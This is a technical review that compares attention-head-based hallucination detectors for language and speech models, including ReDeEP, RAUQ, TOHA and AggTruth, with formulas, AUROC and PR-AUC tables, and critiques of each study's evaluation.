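Qi and colleagues expect hallucinated tokens to have jagged attention and well-supported ones to have smooth attention. But the feature can't distinguish jagged attention from sharply focused attention. A head that finds the right word in the document might put 0.4 on one of the four tokens and nothing on the others, and the feature would again be 0.2. The classifier can also give each head a positive or negative coefficient, so good detection doesn't confirm that jagged attention signals hallucination.

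The detector works slightly better than Lookback Lens. The table gives the average AUROC for single tokens over four datasets from two benchmarks, RAGTruth and HalluRAG.

| Model | Lookback Lens | Entropy per head | Fourier feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.805 |
| Llama 13B | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.848 | 0.830 | 0.853 |

The Fourier feature scores higher than Lookback Lens in 10 of the 12 individual comparisons, most clearly on the 13B model's summaries (0.736 against 0.670). It has twice as many inputs as Lookback Lens, but so does the entropy detector, which does worse than both. Qi and colleagues also report that their detector transfers better between tasks. They didn't test the plain sum of attention to the passage, so their results don't show whether the Fourier feature beats AggTruth.

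AggTruth also repeats the test with fewer heads on the 7B model, again ranking heads by coefficient size. On RAGTruth, AUROC falls from 0.821 with all heads to 0.792 with 100, 0.768 with 50 and 0.700 with 10. On HalluRAG, it falls from 0.763 to 0.723, 0.681 and 0.637 for the same head counts.

Qi and colleagues see "pronounced sparsity" in these numbers because 100 heads recover about 95% of the original AUROC. Chuang and colleagues saw a similar decline and concluded that the information is not concentrated in a few heads. The 95% figure overstates how much of the detector's performance remains, because it is measured from 0 instead of from chance, which is 0.5. Measured from chance, the 100 heads keep 91% of the full detector's advantage on RAGTruth and 85% on HalluRAG. With 100 heads, the Fourier detector also does worse than Lookback Lens with all of its heads, by 0.011 on RAGTruth and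 0.018 on HalluRAG.

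## ReDeEP: heads chosen because they copy from the context

All the selectors in AggTruth use labelled examples to find useful heads. Heads can also be chosen for what they do. If the answer to a question is in the supplied document, the heads that copy text from the document are natural candidates for a detector. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) builds such a detector for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

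### Retrieval heads and what happens without them

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy from long texts. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. When the model writes a token of the needle, a head gets credit if its largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. The head's score is

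retrieval score = needle tokens credited to the head / all needle tokens

averaged over about 600 tests per model. A head that gets credit for 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9 on that test.

Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score exceeds 0.1. In the models they tested, about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and roughly 45% to 73% scored zero.

They then masked heads, which removes their contribution. Masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50. Masking random heads did much less damage. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking retrieval heads also lowered the score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. When the model answered from memory without reasoning step by step, masking either kind made little difference.

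The retrieval score misses any head that helps the model paraphrase. If the document says "purchased" and the model writes "bought", no head gets credit. The score also counts only a head's largest attention weight, so a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the prompt's first token and 0.3 on the right word gets no credit either. Summaries depend on paraphrase much more than the needle test does, so retrieval heads may be only some of the heads that keep a summary faithful.

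### How ReDeEP identifies copying heads

Sun and colleagues don't use the retrieval score. They identify *copying heads* from the model's weights, without running the model on any text. For each head, they consider the matrix

M = U × OV × E

Here E turns a token into a vector, OV combines the head's value and output matrices, and U turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each diagonal entry of M gives the head's direct effect on a token's score when the head attends to that same token. In a copying head, these effects are mostly positive.

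The established test is the share of M's eigenvalues that are positive, but finding them requires a lot of computation for a large model. Sun and colleagues instead use the trace, which is the sum of M's diagonal entries and equals the sum of its eigenvalues. They rank heads by the absolute value of the trace and combine this with a second ranking based on rough bounds for the eigenvalues.

Taking the absolute value is odd, because a large negative trace means the head lowers the score of the tokens it attends to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes such a head in GPT-2 Small, which counteracts the model's tendency to repeat earlier tokens. The trace ranking, as ReDeEP describes it, can't distinguish a head like this from a copying head.

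The two methods also test different parts of copying. The retrieval score depends on where a head attends, while ReDeEP's score depends on what the head would do with a token it attended to. A head could therefore pass ReDeEP's test even if it almost always attends to the first token. The paper doesn't report how far the two sets of heads overlap.

### The two scores

The *external context score* (ECS) measures how similar a new token is to the text a head attends to. For each head, Sun and colleagues keep the 10% of context tokens with the largest attention weights. They average these tokens' hidden states in the last layer to get a vector e, and compare it with x(n), the last-layer hidden state at token n:

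ECS(head, n) = e · x(n) / (‖e‖ × ‖x(n)‖)

This is the cosine similarity, and it can be high for a paraphrase because "bought" and "purchased" probably have similar hidden states.

Attention affects the score only by determining which tokens make the top 10%. A head that gives the document 0.9 of its attention gets the same score as one that gives it 0.01, if both have the same top tokens. In a 1,000-token document, e averages 100 tokens equally, so three tokens that receive nearly all of a head's attention make up only 3% of the average. The ECS is therefore very different from the lookback ratio, which measures how much attention the context gets.

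*FACTUM* (2026), a paper on false citations, objects that the ECS covers the entire prompt, including the first token. ReDeEP's published formula, however, covers only the retrieved context.

The *parametric knowledge score* (PKS) is meant to measure how much the model draws on stored facts. It compares the model's predictions before and after a feed-forward layer. To get a prediction from the middle of the model, Sun and colleagues use the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is the square of the distance used in AggTruth:

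PKS(layer, n) = JSD(prediction before, prediction after)

A feed-forward layer could also change the prediction for other reasons, such as supplying a better word for something in the document. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object that Sun and colleagues linked both scores to hallucination but never checked that the scores measure the use of context and stored knowledge.

ReDeEP combines the scores into

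H(n) = α × (sum of PKS over selected layers) − β × (sum of ECS over selected heads)

and averages H(n) over the response. A higher value means the response is more likely to be a hallucination. All selected heads share the same β, so ReDeEP selects heads and then pools them, without learning separate coefficients.

Sun and colleagues ranked the heads by copying score, but they used labelled data to choose the number of heads to keep, the number of layers and β. The tuned detectors use between 1 and 11 heads.

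ReDeEP also has a faster version that works on chunks of text. It pairs each chunk of the response with the document chunk that gets the most attention, then measures their similarity with a separate embedding model. Attention only chooses the pairs, so much of this version's success could come from the embedding model. To check this, the paper would need a baseline that ignores attention and pairs each response chunk with the most similar document chunk, but it doesn't include one.

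### Results by model and score

The main test uses *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses in which human annotators marked unsupported words. The responses come from six models and cover question answering, news summaries and data-to-text writing, where the model turns structured data into prose. The second dataset, Dolly (AC), contains question-answering, summarization and information-extraction tasks with accurate context. Sun and colleagues had annotators label more responses for both datasets.

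The table gives AUROC for the token version, then the chunk version. The last column shows the best of the other detectors in the paper.

| Dataset and model | ECS only | PKS only | Both | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.723 / 0.710 | 0.695 / 0.618 | 0.733 / 0.746 | 0.729 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.804 / 0.723 | 0.721 / 0.661 | 0.818 / 0.824 | 0.809 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.734 / 0.692 | 0.610 / 0.608 | 0.752 / 0.729 | 0.709 |
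| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.663 / 0.755 | 0.667 / 0.638 | 0.688 / 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.686 / 0.738 | 0.664 / 0.679 | 0.723 / 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Dolly, Llama-3-8B | 0.611 / 0.617 | 0.633 / 0.733 | 0.670 / 0.735 | 0.704 |

On RAGTruth, both versions beat every other detector, but for the Llama-2 models the lead is less than 0.02. On Dolly, the chunk version leads by 0.03 to 0.12, while the token version loses on two models and nearly ties on the third. The Dolly results are noisier. The recall figures for Llama-2-7B are consistent with a test set with only 57 or 58 hallucinated responses, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

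Most of the token version's performance on RAGTruth comes from the ECS, since adding the PKS raises AUROC by less than 0.02. The PKS contributes more in the chunk version, where it adds 0.10 for Llama-2-13B. On Dolly, the PKS alone beats the ECS alone in three of the six comparisons.

### Do the heads have to be copying heads?

Sun and colleagues support their choice of copying heads by showing that heads with higher copying scores tend to have an ECS that differs more between truthful and hallucinated responses. The correlation across heads is 0.41, so the copying score explains only about 17% of the variation in that difference, and many heads with low copying scores may detect hallucinations just as well. The paper doesn't compare detection using copying heads with detection using all heads, random heads or heads chosen using labels.

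In Llama-2-7B, the average ECS was higher in truthful responses for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. The formula makes some of this agreement likely, because every head's score uses the same hidden state x(n) and different heads' top tokens can overlap. The tuned token version for Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth uses only one head. If most heads carry the same signal, such a detector could do well with almost any single head.

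Later detectors have dropped the requirement that heads copy from the context. *InterpDetect* (2025) found that the ECS of every head correlated negatively with hallucination. After examining copying heads, it computes the score for all heads and uses feature selection during training to choose among them.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) uses RAGTruth's training labels to weight each head by the difference between its mean scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation. This weighted sum beats the plain mean by "0.43 to 0.52 AUC points" on RAGTruth's validation data. If these are percentage points, the gain is about 0.005 in AUROC, which hardly justifies the weights. If they are on the scale from 0 to 1, the plain mean scored at most 0.57. The comparison could therefore favor either weighting the heads or averaging them, depending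 on the unit. It also doesn't test copying heads separately.

### Predicting hallucinations and causing them

A head's score can predict unfaithful text without the head causing it. Sun and colleagues claim both prediction and causation, and they tested causation by intervening in Llama-2-7B. They replaced the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random numbers and, for comparison, did the same to nearby heads in the same layers. Disrupting the copying heads lowered the probability of truthful responses significantly more. In a similar test, multiplying the output of five feed-forward layers linked to hallucination by ten was more harmful than doing the same to neighbouring layers.

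So the model relies on its copying heads when it produces truthful text. But a truthful response can become less probable because gibberish has become more probable, and this experiment didn't check whether the model would write hallucinations instead. The masking experiments of Wu and colleagues are better evidence that removing such heads can cause hallucinations. When they masked a model's retrieval heads, it fluently recommended going to the beach when it should have recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park.

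The evidence is mixed on whether attention misses the relevant text during ordinary hallucinations. When unmasked models hallucinated on the needle test, Wu and colleagues found that the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. On RAGTruth, Sun and colleagues found that attention usually went to the relevant passage. They took the document passage that received the most attention while Llama-2-7B wrote unsupported text, and asked GPT-4o whether this passage could support the existence of the conflict in the response. The answer was yes in 77.5% of cases.

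ReDeEP concludes that the model usually attends to the right information and then loses it, perhaps because of copy-suppression heads. The paper doesn't test that explanation. The 77.5% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-4o would say yes to a random passage, especially as RAGTruth's documents are much shorter than the needle test's. But if the conclusion is right, low attention to the document can't be the main cause of these hallucinations, and detectors that measure only the amount of attention will miss many of them.

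Sun and colleagues also tried to prevent hallucinations with a method called AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN). When H(n) exceeds a threshold, AARF amplifies the output of the copying heads and shrinks that of the selected feed-forward layers, multiplying them by 5 and 0.2 respectively for RAGTruth. Overall, GPT-4o judged the resulting answers more truthful than the original model's.

The AARF comparison is weak evidence that copying heads cause hallucinations. AARF changes heads and feed-forward layers together, and the paper doesn't report what happens when other heads are changed. The comparison also wasn't blind, because the prompt for GPT-4o labelled one answer "AARF" and the other "Baseline", and put AARF's answer first.

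### Retests on RAGTruth and beyond

RAGTruth combines three tasks with very different hallucination rates. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested a naive classifier whose only input is the task a response belongs to. Its AUROC was very close to ReDeEP's, and its scores correlated better with the labels. ReDeEP also did worse on individual tasks than on the full dataset.

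Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 data-to-text responses contain hallucinations, but only 70 of 200 other responses do. A detector that gives every data-to-text response a high score and every other response a low score has an AUROC of 0.75, about the same as ReDeEP on Llama-2-7B. But it can't distinguish faithful responses from hallucinated ones within any task. ReDeEP's score on the full dataset is therefore poor evidence that it detects unfaithful text.

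Yeh and colleagues reran ReDeEP and compared it with their own detector, LUMINA, which doesn't select heads. LUMINA measures the use of context by replacing the retrieved documents with random ones and checking how much the model's predictions change. It measures the use of stored knowledge by tracking how late in the layers the model settles on its prediction. The table also includes a much simpler detector, the length-normalized entropy of the model's predictions.

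| Dataset and detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, ReDeEP | 0.727 | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.762 |
| RAGTruth, entropy | 0.696 | 0.768 | 0.707 | 0.761 |
| RAGTruth, LUMINA | 0.765 | 0.857 | 0.745 | 0.769 |
| HalluRAG, ReDeEP | 0.677 | 0.765 | – | 0.787 |
| HalluRAG, entropy | 0.910 | 0.783 | – | 0.919 |
| HalluRAG, LUMINA | 0.915 | 0.917 | – | 0.990 |

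ReDeEP's RAGTruth results here are close to the published ones, which therefore seem reproducible. But entropy does better here than in the original paper, which reports 0.591 for both Llama-2 models. All the published results for entropy and three other baselines are identical for the 7B and 13B models, which looks like a copying error. ReDeEP's lead over simple baselines was probably smaller than it appeared.

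On HalluRAG, a question-answering dataset, ReDeEP scores lower than entropy on all three models. The precision and recall figures imply a test set of only 79 responses per model, with 10 to 20 hallucinations, so small differences are unreliable. But the gap of 0.23 on Llama-2-7B is too large to dismiss as noise.

Possible errors in RAGTruth's labels add further uncertainty. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify a sample of LUMINA's errors, and it attributed 32% of the false alarms and 16% of the missed hallucinations to incorrect labels. Another 64% of the misses came from summaries, which tend to get low hallucination scores overall. Yeh and colleagues recommend evaluating each task separately.

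The most recent retest, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), ran ReDeEP's chunk version with its official code. The chunk version scored 0.747 on Llama-2-7B's own RAGTruth responses and 0.798 on Llama-2-13B's. On TRIVIA+, the paper's new dataset of questions with longer documents, it scored 0.593 and 0.600. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.766 on TRIVIA+ when asked directly whether each answer contained a hallucination.

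Part of the drop comes from a memory limit. ReDeEP has to store every head's full attention matrix, which grows with the square of the text's length. For 14% of the responses with the 7B model and 22% with the 13B model, this exceeded the memory of a 95 GB graphics card, and Chen and colleagues gave those responses a default score of 0.5. If comparisons involving those responses are right half the time, the AUROC on the remaining responses is about 0.63 for the 7B model and 0.66 for the 13B model, still far below the RAGTruth results.

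Llama-2 didn't write any of the TRIVIA+ answers, which may also lower the scores, especially for the 13B model. On RAGTruth, the 13B model's AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.727 when the test included other models' responses, while the 7B model's fell only from 0.747 to 0.737. TRIVIA+ also contains only question answering, so ReDeEP can't benefit from the high hallucination rate of data-to-text responses.

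## RAUQ and TOHA: a few heads chosen with few or no labels

RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification) chooses its heads by a rule that uses no labels, whereas ReDeEP needs labelled examples to decide how many copying heads to keep. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues designed RAUQ to score how uncertain a model is about a whole answer, summary or translation (*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, 2025).

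### One head per layer

The method grew out of examples like one in which Llama-3.1 8B, asked what King Henry holds in a portrait of Henry VIII, wrongly mentioned a falcon. One head in layer 29 usually gave a fairly high attention weight to the preceding token, but that weight dropped sharply at "falcon". Most other heads in the layer gave the preceding token little weight throughout.

RAUQ therefore measures attention to the preceding token of the answer, not to a constraint, a document or any other part of the prompt. When a head's weight on the preceding token falls, its weight on other tokens must rise, and those could be in the document. A low value may therefore signal uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that the model ignored its source.

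For an answer of N tokens, RAUQ computes for each head

mean weight(head) = [weight(2, 1) + weight(3, 2) + … + weight(N, N − 1)] / (N − 1)

and keeps the head with the highest mean in each layer. It does this only in the middle third of the model, which in Llama-3.1 8B means layers 10 to 22, so it uses 13 of the 1,024 heads. It also repeats the selection for every answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues expect the head with the highest mean to show the greatest contrast between right and wrong answers, but the rule itself never checks this.

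### The recurrence

A model that has just written a wrong word can be very sure of the next one, because the next word follows naturally from the mistake. To carry the earlier doubt forward, RAUQ combines each token's probability p with the confidence of the token before it:

confidence(1) = p(1)

confidence(i) = α × p(i) + (1 − α) × weight(i, i − 1) × confidence(i − 1)

The constant α is 0.2 for base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Here are three tokens with invented probabilities and weights:

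| Token | p | Weight on preceding token | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.900 | 0.592 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.592 | 0.227 |

The model gives the third token a probability of 0.9, but the token's confidence is only 0.227 because the head hardly attends to the second token. If that attention weight were 0.6, the confidence would be 0.464.

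Each layer then gets an uncertainty score, the negative mean of the logarithms:

uncertainty(layer) = −[ln confidence(1) + … + ln confidence(N)] / N

For the three tokens above, this is 0.70. If the selected head in another layer had kept its weight at 0.6 on the third token, that layer would score 0.47. RAUQ takes the maximum over the layers, here 0.70, so a single head determines each answer's score.

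The score also depends on the answer's length, despite the division by N. Suppose every token has a probability of 1 and every weight is 0.5. The confidences are then 1, 0.6, 0.44 and so on, approaching 0.33. A one-token answer scores 0, a three-token answer scores 0.44, and a very long one approaches 1.10.

### How much the selected heads add

With α = 1, RAUQ ignores attention and ranks answers as *perplexity* does, a standard measure of how improbable the generated text is under the model. Comparing RAUQ with perplexity as a baseline therefore shows what the heads contribute. The table gives AUROC for RAUQ, then for perplexity. Depending on the dataset, an answer counts as good if it is correct or if an automatic quality score passes a threshold.

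| Model | Questions | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.724 / 0.701 | 0.815 / 0.812 | 0.713 / 0.690 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.705 / 0.705 | 0.629 / 0.661 | 0.715 / 0.713 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.752 / 0.735 | 0.772 / 0.766 | 0.718 / 0.699 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.726 / 0.713 | 0.597 / 0.606 | 0.727 / 0.715 |

RAUQ averages 0.716 and perplexity 0.710. The gain is clearest for translations and questions. On summaries, where most errors should be contextual hallucinations, RAUQ does worse than perplexity on two of the four models, not surprisingly for a feature that ignores the document.

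The paper mainly reports the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as a system discards the most uncertain ones, up to half of them. Random discarding gives 0 and perfect discarding gives 1. On Llama-3.1 8B, the mean PRR over twelve datasets is 0.413 for RAUQ and 0.370 for perplexity. But other tables in the paper give 0.388 and 0.395 for what appears to be the same RAUQ detector on the same model, mainly because its score on CNN/DM summaries is 0.452 in one table and below 0.2 in the others. A difference of 0.02 between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

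One test casts some doubt on the falcon example as an explanation. If a sudden drop in attention is the signal, comparing each weight with the same head's recent average should help. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried three versions of this comparison, and all did worse than the raw weight, with mean PRRs of 0.289 to 0.366. The head's general level of attention over an answer seems to matter at least as much as sudden drops.

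For models trained to follow instructions, a version of RAUQ sets α to 0.9, so the attention term has a coefficient of only 0.1. It also replaces the token's probability with a measure based on the entropy of the model's prediction. This version averages 0.379 over two models, compared with 0.365 for entropy alone.

### Selected head or layer average in the original paper

Vazhentsev and colleagues plotted the mean attention to the preceding token for correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. The difference between correct and incorrect answers was clear in the selected head but mostly disappeared in the average over the layer's heads. But a larger difference in means doesn't guarantee better detection, because averaging over heads also removes noise.

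They came closer to a fair test by modifying Attention Score, an older detector that adds up the logarithms of attention weights and needs neither labels nor token probabilities. Its mean PRR on Llama-3.1 8B was 0.101 with all heads and only the answer's tokens, and 0.144 with the selected heads. Selection raised the score on nine datasets and lowered it on three, and two datasets account for over 70% of the total gain. On one of those two, a set of medical questions, the score rose from −0.305 to −0.113, which is still worse than discarding answers at random.

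So selection beat averaging here, but both versions were poor detectors. Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't test the full RAUQ with head-averaged attention.

### The Map of Misbelief: two changes to RAUQ

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) ran that missing test in *The Map of Misbelief*. They replaced the selected head with the mean over all heads in the layer. Separately, they replaced the weight on the preceding token with the mean weight on all input tokens, or on all earlier tokens including the input. Another variant, *rollout*, averages the heads and then multiplies the resulting attention matrices across layers to estimate how attention compounds through the model.

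They distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the supplied text or invents details that aren't in it. An *extrinsic* hallucination is a wrong or invented answer to a question asked without a text, which is close to what other studies call a factual error. The results don't separate answers that contradict a document from answers that add unsupported details to it.

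For intrinsic hallucinations, the paper gives exact scores for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on passages that contradict themselves. The right response is to notice the conflict. These are the AUROCs:

| Attention to | Selected head | Mean over heads | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding token | 0.709 | 0.696 | 0.685 |
| Input tokens | 0.722 | 0.703 | – |
| All earlier tokens | 0.722 | 0.703 | 0.682 |

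The selected head scores highest in every row, by 0.01 to 0.02, and attention to the input scores about 0.01 higher than attention to the preceding token. Perplexity scores only 0.504.

Hajji and colleagues plot the scores for extrinsic hallucinations but don't give the numbers or discuss whether selection or averaging did better. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, was the best detector of these hallucinations. It did no better than chance on the self-contradicting passages (0.469), probably because the model gives much the same wrong answer each time.

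They do print AUROCs for all datasets pooled, intrinsic and extrinsic together with three ordinary question sets:

| Model | Perplexity | Preceding token, selected head | Preceding token, mean over heads | All earlier tokens, mean over heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.758 | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.800 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.803 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.797 |
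| Falcon-10B | 0.756 | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.676 | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.766 |

Here the mean over heads beats the selected head on five of six models, by 0.004 to 0.007, and loses on Gemma by 0.006.

### Why the average may win without using attention

These variants use much less attention than their names suggest. A head's weights sum to 1, so its mean weight on a 400-token input can't exceed 1/400, or 0.0025. If α is 0.2 and a token has a probability of 0.9, the first term of the recurrence is 0.18 and the attention term is at most 0.002. Without that term, and with the first token keeping its full probability as in the original method, the score becomes

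uncertainty ≈ −(mean of ln p) + [(N − 1) / N] × ln(1/α)

The first part is the logarithm of perplexity. The second depends only on the answer's length and is 0 for one token, 0.80 for two and 1.45 for ten. Attention to the input can then change the ranking only among answers with nearly equal scores.

Averaging over heads has a similar effect on the preceding-token version, because most heads give that token little weight. This would explain why the last two columns of the pooled table are almost the same. Hajji and colleagues attribute the near-identical results for input tokens and all earlier tokens to low attention values.

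The large improvement over perplexity may therefore come mostly from length. The pooled data contain many prompts about nonexistent things, and an invented description is probably longer than an admission of ignorance. A baseline that combines perplexity with length would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one. A detector can also score well on pooled data by telling the datasets apart. Hajji and colleagues found that the averaged score for Mistral-7B differed clearly between datasets but separated right from wrong answers less well within the unanswerable questions.

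They also tuned α to maximize AUROC on some of the benchmarks used in the evaluation. If the variants got different values of α, their length terms also differed, which could account for gaps of 0.01 or 0.02. The comparison is weak evidence that the selected head is better on self-contradicting passages and that the average is better on pooled data. It provides little evidence about attention to the input as a feature, because the recurrence nearly removes that attention.

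### TOHA: distance between the response and the prompt

TOHA (Topology-based Hallucination Detector), which Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, does use attention to the prompt. It is meant for models that answer from retrieved documents. For each head, it treats the tokens as points in a graph and gives two tokens a short link if the attention between them is high:

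length(i, j) = 1 − weight(i, j)

TOHA treats all prompt tokens as already connected. It then connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens, using the set of links with the smallest total length (a minimum spanning forest). This total length is the head's feature, and a larger value means that the response is less closely tied to the prompt.

In a two-token response, again with invented weights, the first token gives no prompt token more than 0.1, so its link to the prompt has a length of at least 0.9. The second token gives 0.6 to the first response token and 0.3 to one prompt token, so those links have lengths 0.4 and 0.7. The shortest solution joins the second token to the prompt and the first token to the second, for a total of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. If both tokens had instead given 0.8 to some prompt token, the total would be at most 0.4.

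This differs from a lookback ratio or a sum of attention in two ways. A response token with little attention to the prompt can still have a short connection to it through a neighbour that is strongly linked to the prompt. Also, only the strongest links count, so a head that spreads 0.9 of its attention evenly over 90 prompt tokens has a direct link of length 0.99, close to the length of 1 it would have with no attention to the prompt.

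TOHA uses a small set of labelled responses to choose heads. It ranks the heads by how much larger their mean distance is in hallucinated responses than in faithful ones. It then keeps up to ten of the top heads, choosing the number that works best on those examples, and averages their distances to score new responses. Bazarova and colleagues report that larger distances in certain heads correlate with hallucination, and that the detector matches or beats existing methods on several benchmarks.

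Like Attention Tracker, TOHA selects heads and averages them. It fits no coefficients, which suits a small labelled set, but it can't subtract one head from another to cancel shared noise. Choosing heads can still overfit. With 25 hallucinated and 25 faithful examples, an uninformative head's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If a model had 1,024 such heads with independent noise, the best would reach about 0.77 on those examples by chance. Averaging several heads reduces the effect of any one head chosen by luck.

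### What fewer labels gain and lose

RAUQ avoids that risk because it selects heads without labels. Using labels did not measurably improve its results. When Vazhentsev and colleagues used 100 validation examples per task to fix the best head in each layer, the mean PRR was 0.394, compared with 0.395 for the unsupervised rule.

RAUQ also adds little computing time. It raised the average time per answer from 1.16 to 1.17 seconds, while detectors that sample several answers took 6 to 11 seconds.

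RAUQ can do worse than supervised detectors when labelled data for the task are available. On ten datasets with Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ had a mean PRR of 0.432, compared with 0.495 for Lookback Lens and 0.538 for the best supervised detector when these were trained on each target dataset. When the supervised detectors were trained on the other nine datasets instead, Lookback Lens fell to 0.166 and the best of them reached 0.279. RAUQ needs no training, so its score did not change.

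Much of that advantage comes from the token probabilities RAUQ uses rather than from its choice of heads. Perplexity uses no heads, yet it averages 0.385 on the same ten datasets and also beats every supervised detector trained elsewhere. Relying on token probabilities also gives RAUQ a weakness. Most of the wrong TruthfulQA answers that it rated as most certain repeated common misconceptions.

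## Speech and vision-language models: selection and averaging tested directly

A speech model or vision-language model is a language model with an added component that turns a recording or an image into tokens. Its attention heads assign weights to these tokens as they do to words, so a detector can measure attention to a recording or an image as it does to a document.

Two papers make comparisons that most text studies leave out. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) compared selected heads with all heads, including on a kind of speech absent from the training data. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared separate heads with the average over each layer's heads, but neither paper made both comparisons.

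### Four features for speech

Waldendorf and colleagues studied transcripts and translations by Qwen-2-Audio (1,024 attention heads) and Voxtral-3B (960). They defined a hallucination as fluent text that the recording doesn't support. In one example, a French speaker mentioned 15 major disasters in 15 years, and Voxtral's transcript added eighty deaths and a cost of over 500 million euros.

For each head, they compute four features as the model writes each token:

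audio ratio = attention to audio / (attention to audio + attention to the output so far)

audio consistency = correlation between the head's audio weights at this step and at the previous step

audio entropy = entropy of the head's audio weights, rescaled to sum to 1

text entropy = the same for the text of the prompt

The audio ratio is a version of the lookback ratio that uses total attention instead of the mean per token and leaves out the prompt's text, which contains only instructions. If a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the audio and 0.20 to the output so far, its audio ratio is 0.60, regardless of how long the audio or the output is.

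Audio consistency relies on heads whose attention moves forward through the recording as the model transcribes it. Their attention weights change from step to step, so the correlation between weights at successive steps is normally low. In one hallucinated transcript, such a head in Voxtral kept returning to the start of the recording, a pattern that raises this correlation. The feature is less useful for heads that attend to the start even in correct transcripts.

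Unlike the entropy in AggTruth, these two entropies ignore how much attention the audio or prompt gets in total.

Averaging each feature over all steps gives four numbers per head, or 3,840 for Voxtral and 4,096 for Qwen. The classifier, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, is trained on 40,000 recordings from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. An automatic comparison with reference transcripts flagged 1,178 of Voxtral's transcripts as hallucinations. In a hand check of 1,950 examples, 98% of the flagged transcripts were real hallucinations, but the comparison found only 44% of all hallucinations. The detector therefore learns mostly from severe cases, and many milder hallucinations are labeled correct in both training and testing.

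### Results against the model's uncertainty

The main score is *PR-AUC*, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually lowers precision. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

A perfect detector has a PR-AUC of 1, while random guessing scores about the share of positive cases. This share is 0.03 on VoxPopuli. On CALLHOME, which contains noisy phone conversations, it is about 0.16 for Voxtral and 0.21 for Qwen. The detectors in the table below were trained only on VoxPopuli, so CALLHOME tests them on a new domain. The first column of scores gives the better of entropy and perplexity, which need no training.

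| Model and test set | Entropy or perplexity | RAUQ | All heads, four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-Audio, VoxPopuli | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-2-Audio, CALLHOME | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Voxtral-3B, VoxPopuli | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Voxtral-3B, CALLHOME | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The attention features clearly help on parliamentary speeches, especially for Voxtral. On phone conversations, the detector that uses all heads does worse than simple uncertainty measures for both models.

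Qwen's detector also flags 76% of the phone transcripts as hallucinations. Waldendorf and colleagues mainly blame a badly placed threshold, because PR-AUC is about the same on both datasets (0.61 on the phone data and 0.58 on the speeches). But random guessing scores seven times as high on the phone data as on the speeches, so 0.61 is the weaker result. PR-AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold, so moving the threshold would not raise the detector's score to match perplexity's.

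### What a hundred heads are enough for

Waldendorf and colleagues selected heads by ranking them on coefficient size multiplied by the feature's standard deviation, which avoids the scale problem in the ranking for Lookback Lens. With one kind of feature at a time, Voxtral's PR-AUC on VoxPopuli improved little beyond about 100 heads, a tenth of the model's total, similar to the pattern in AggTruth's text models. With five heads, no kind of feature clearly beat perplexity.

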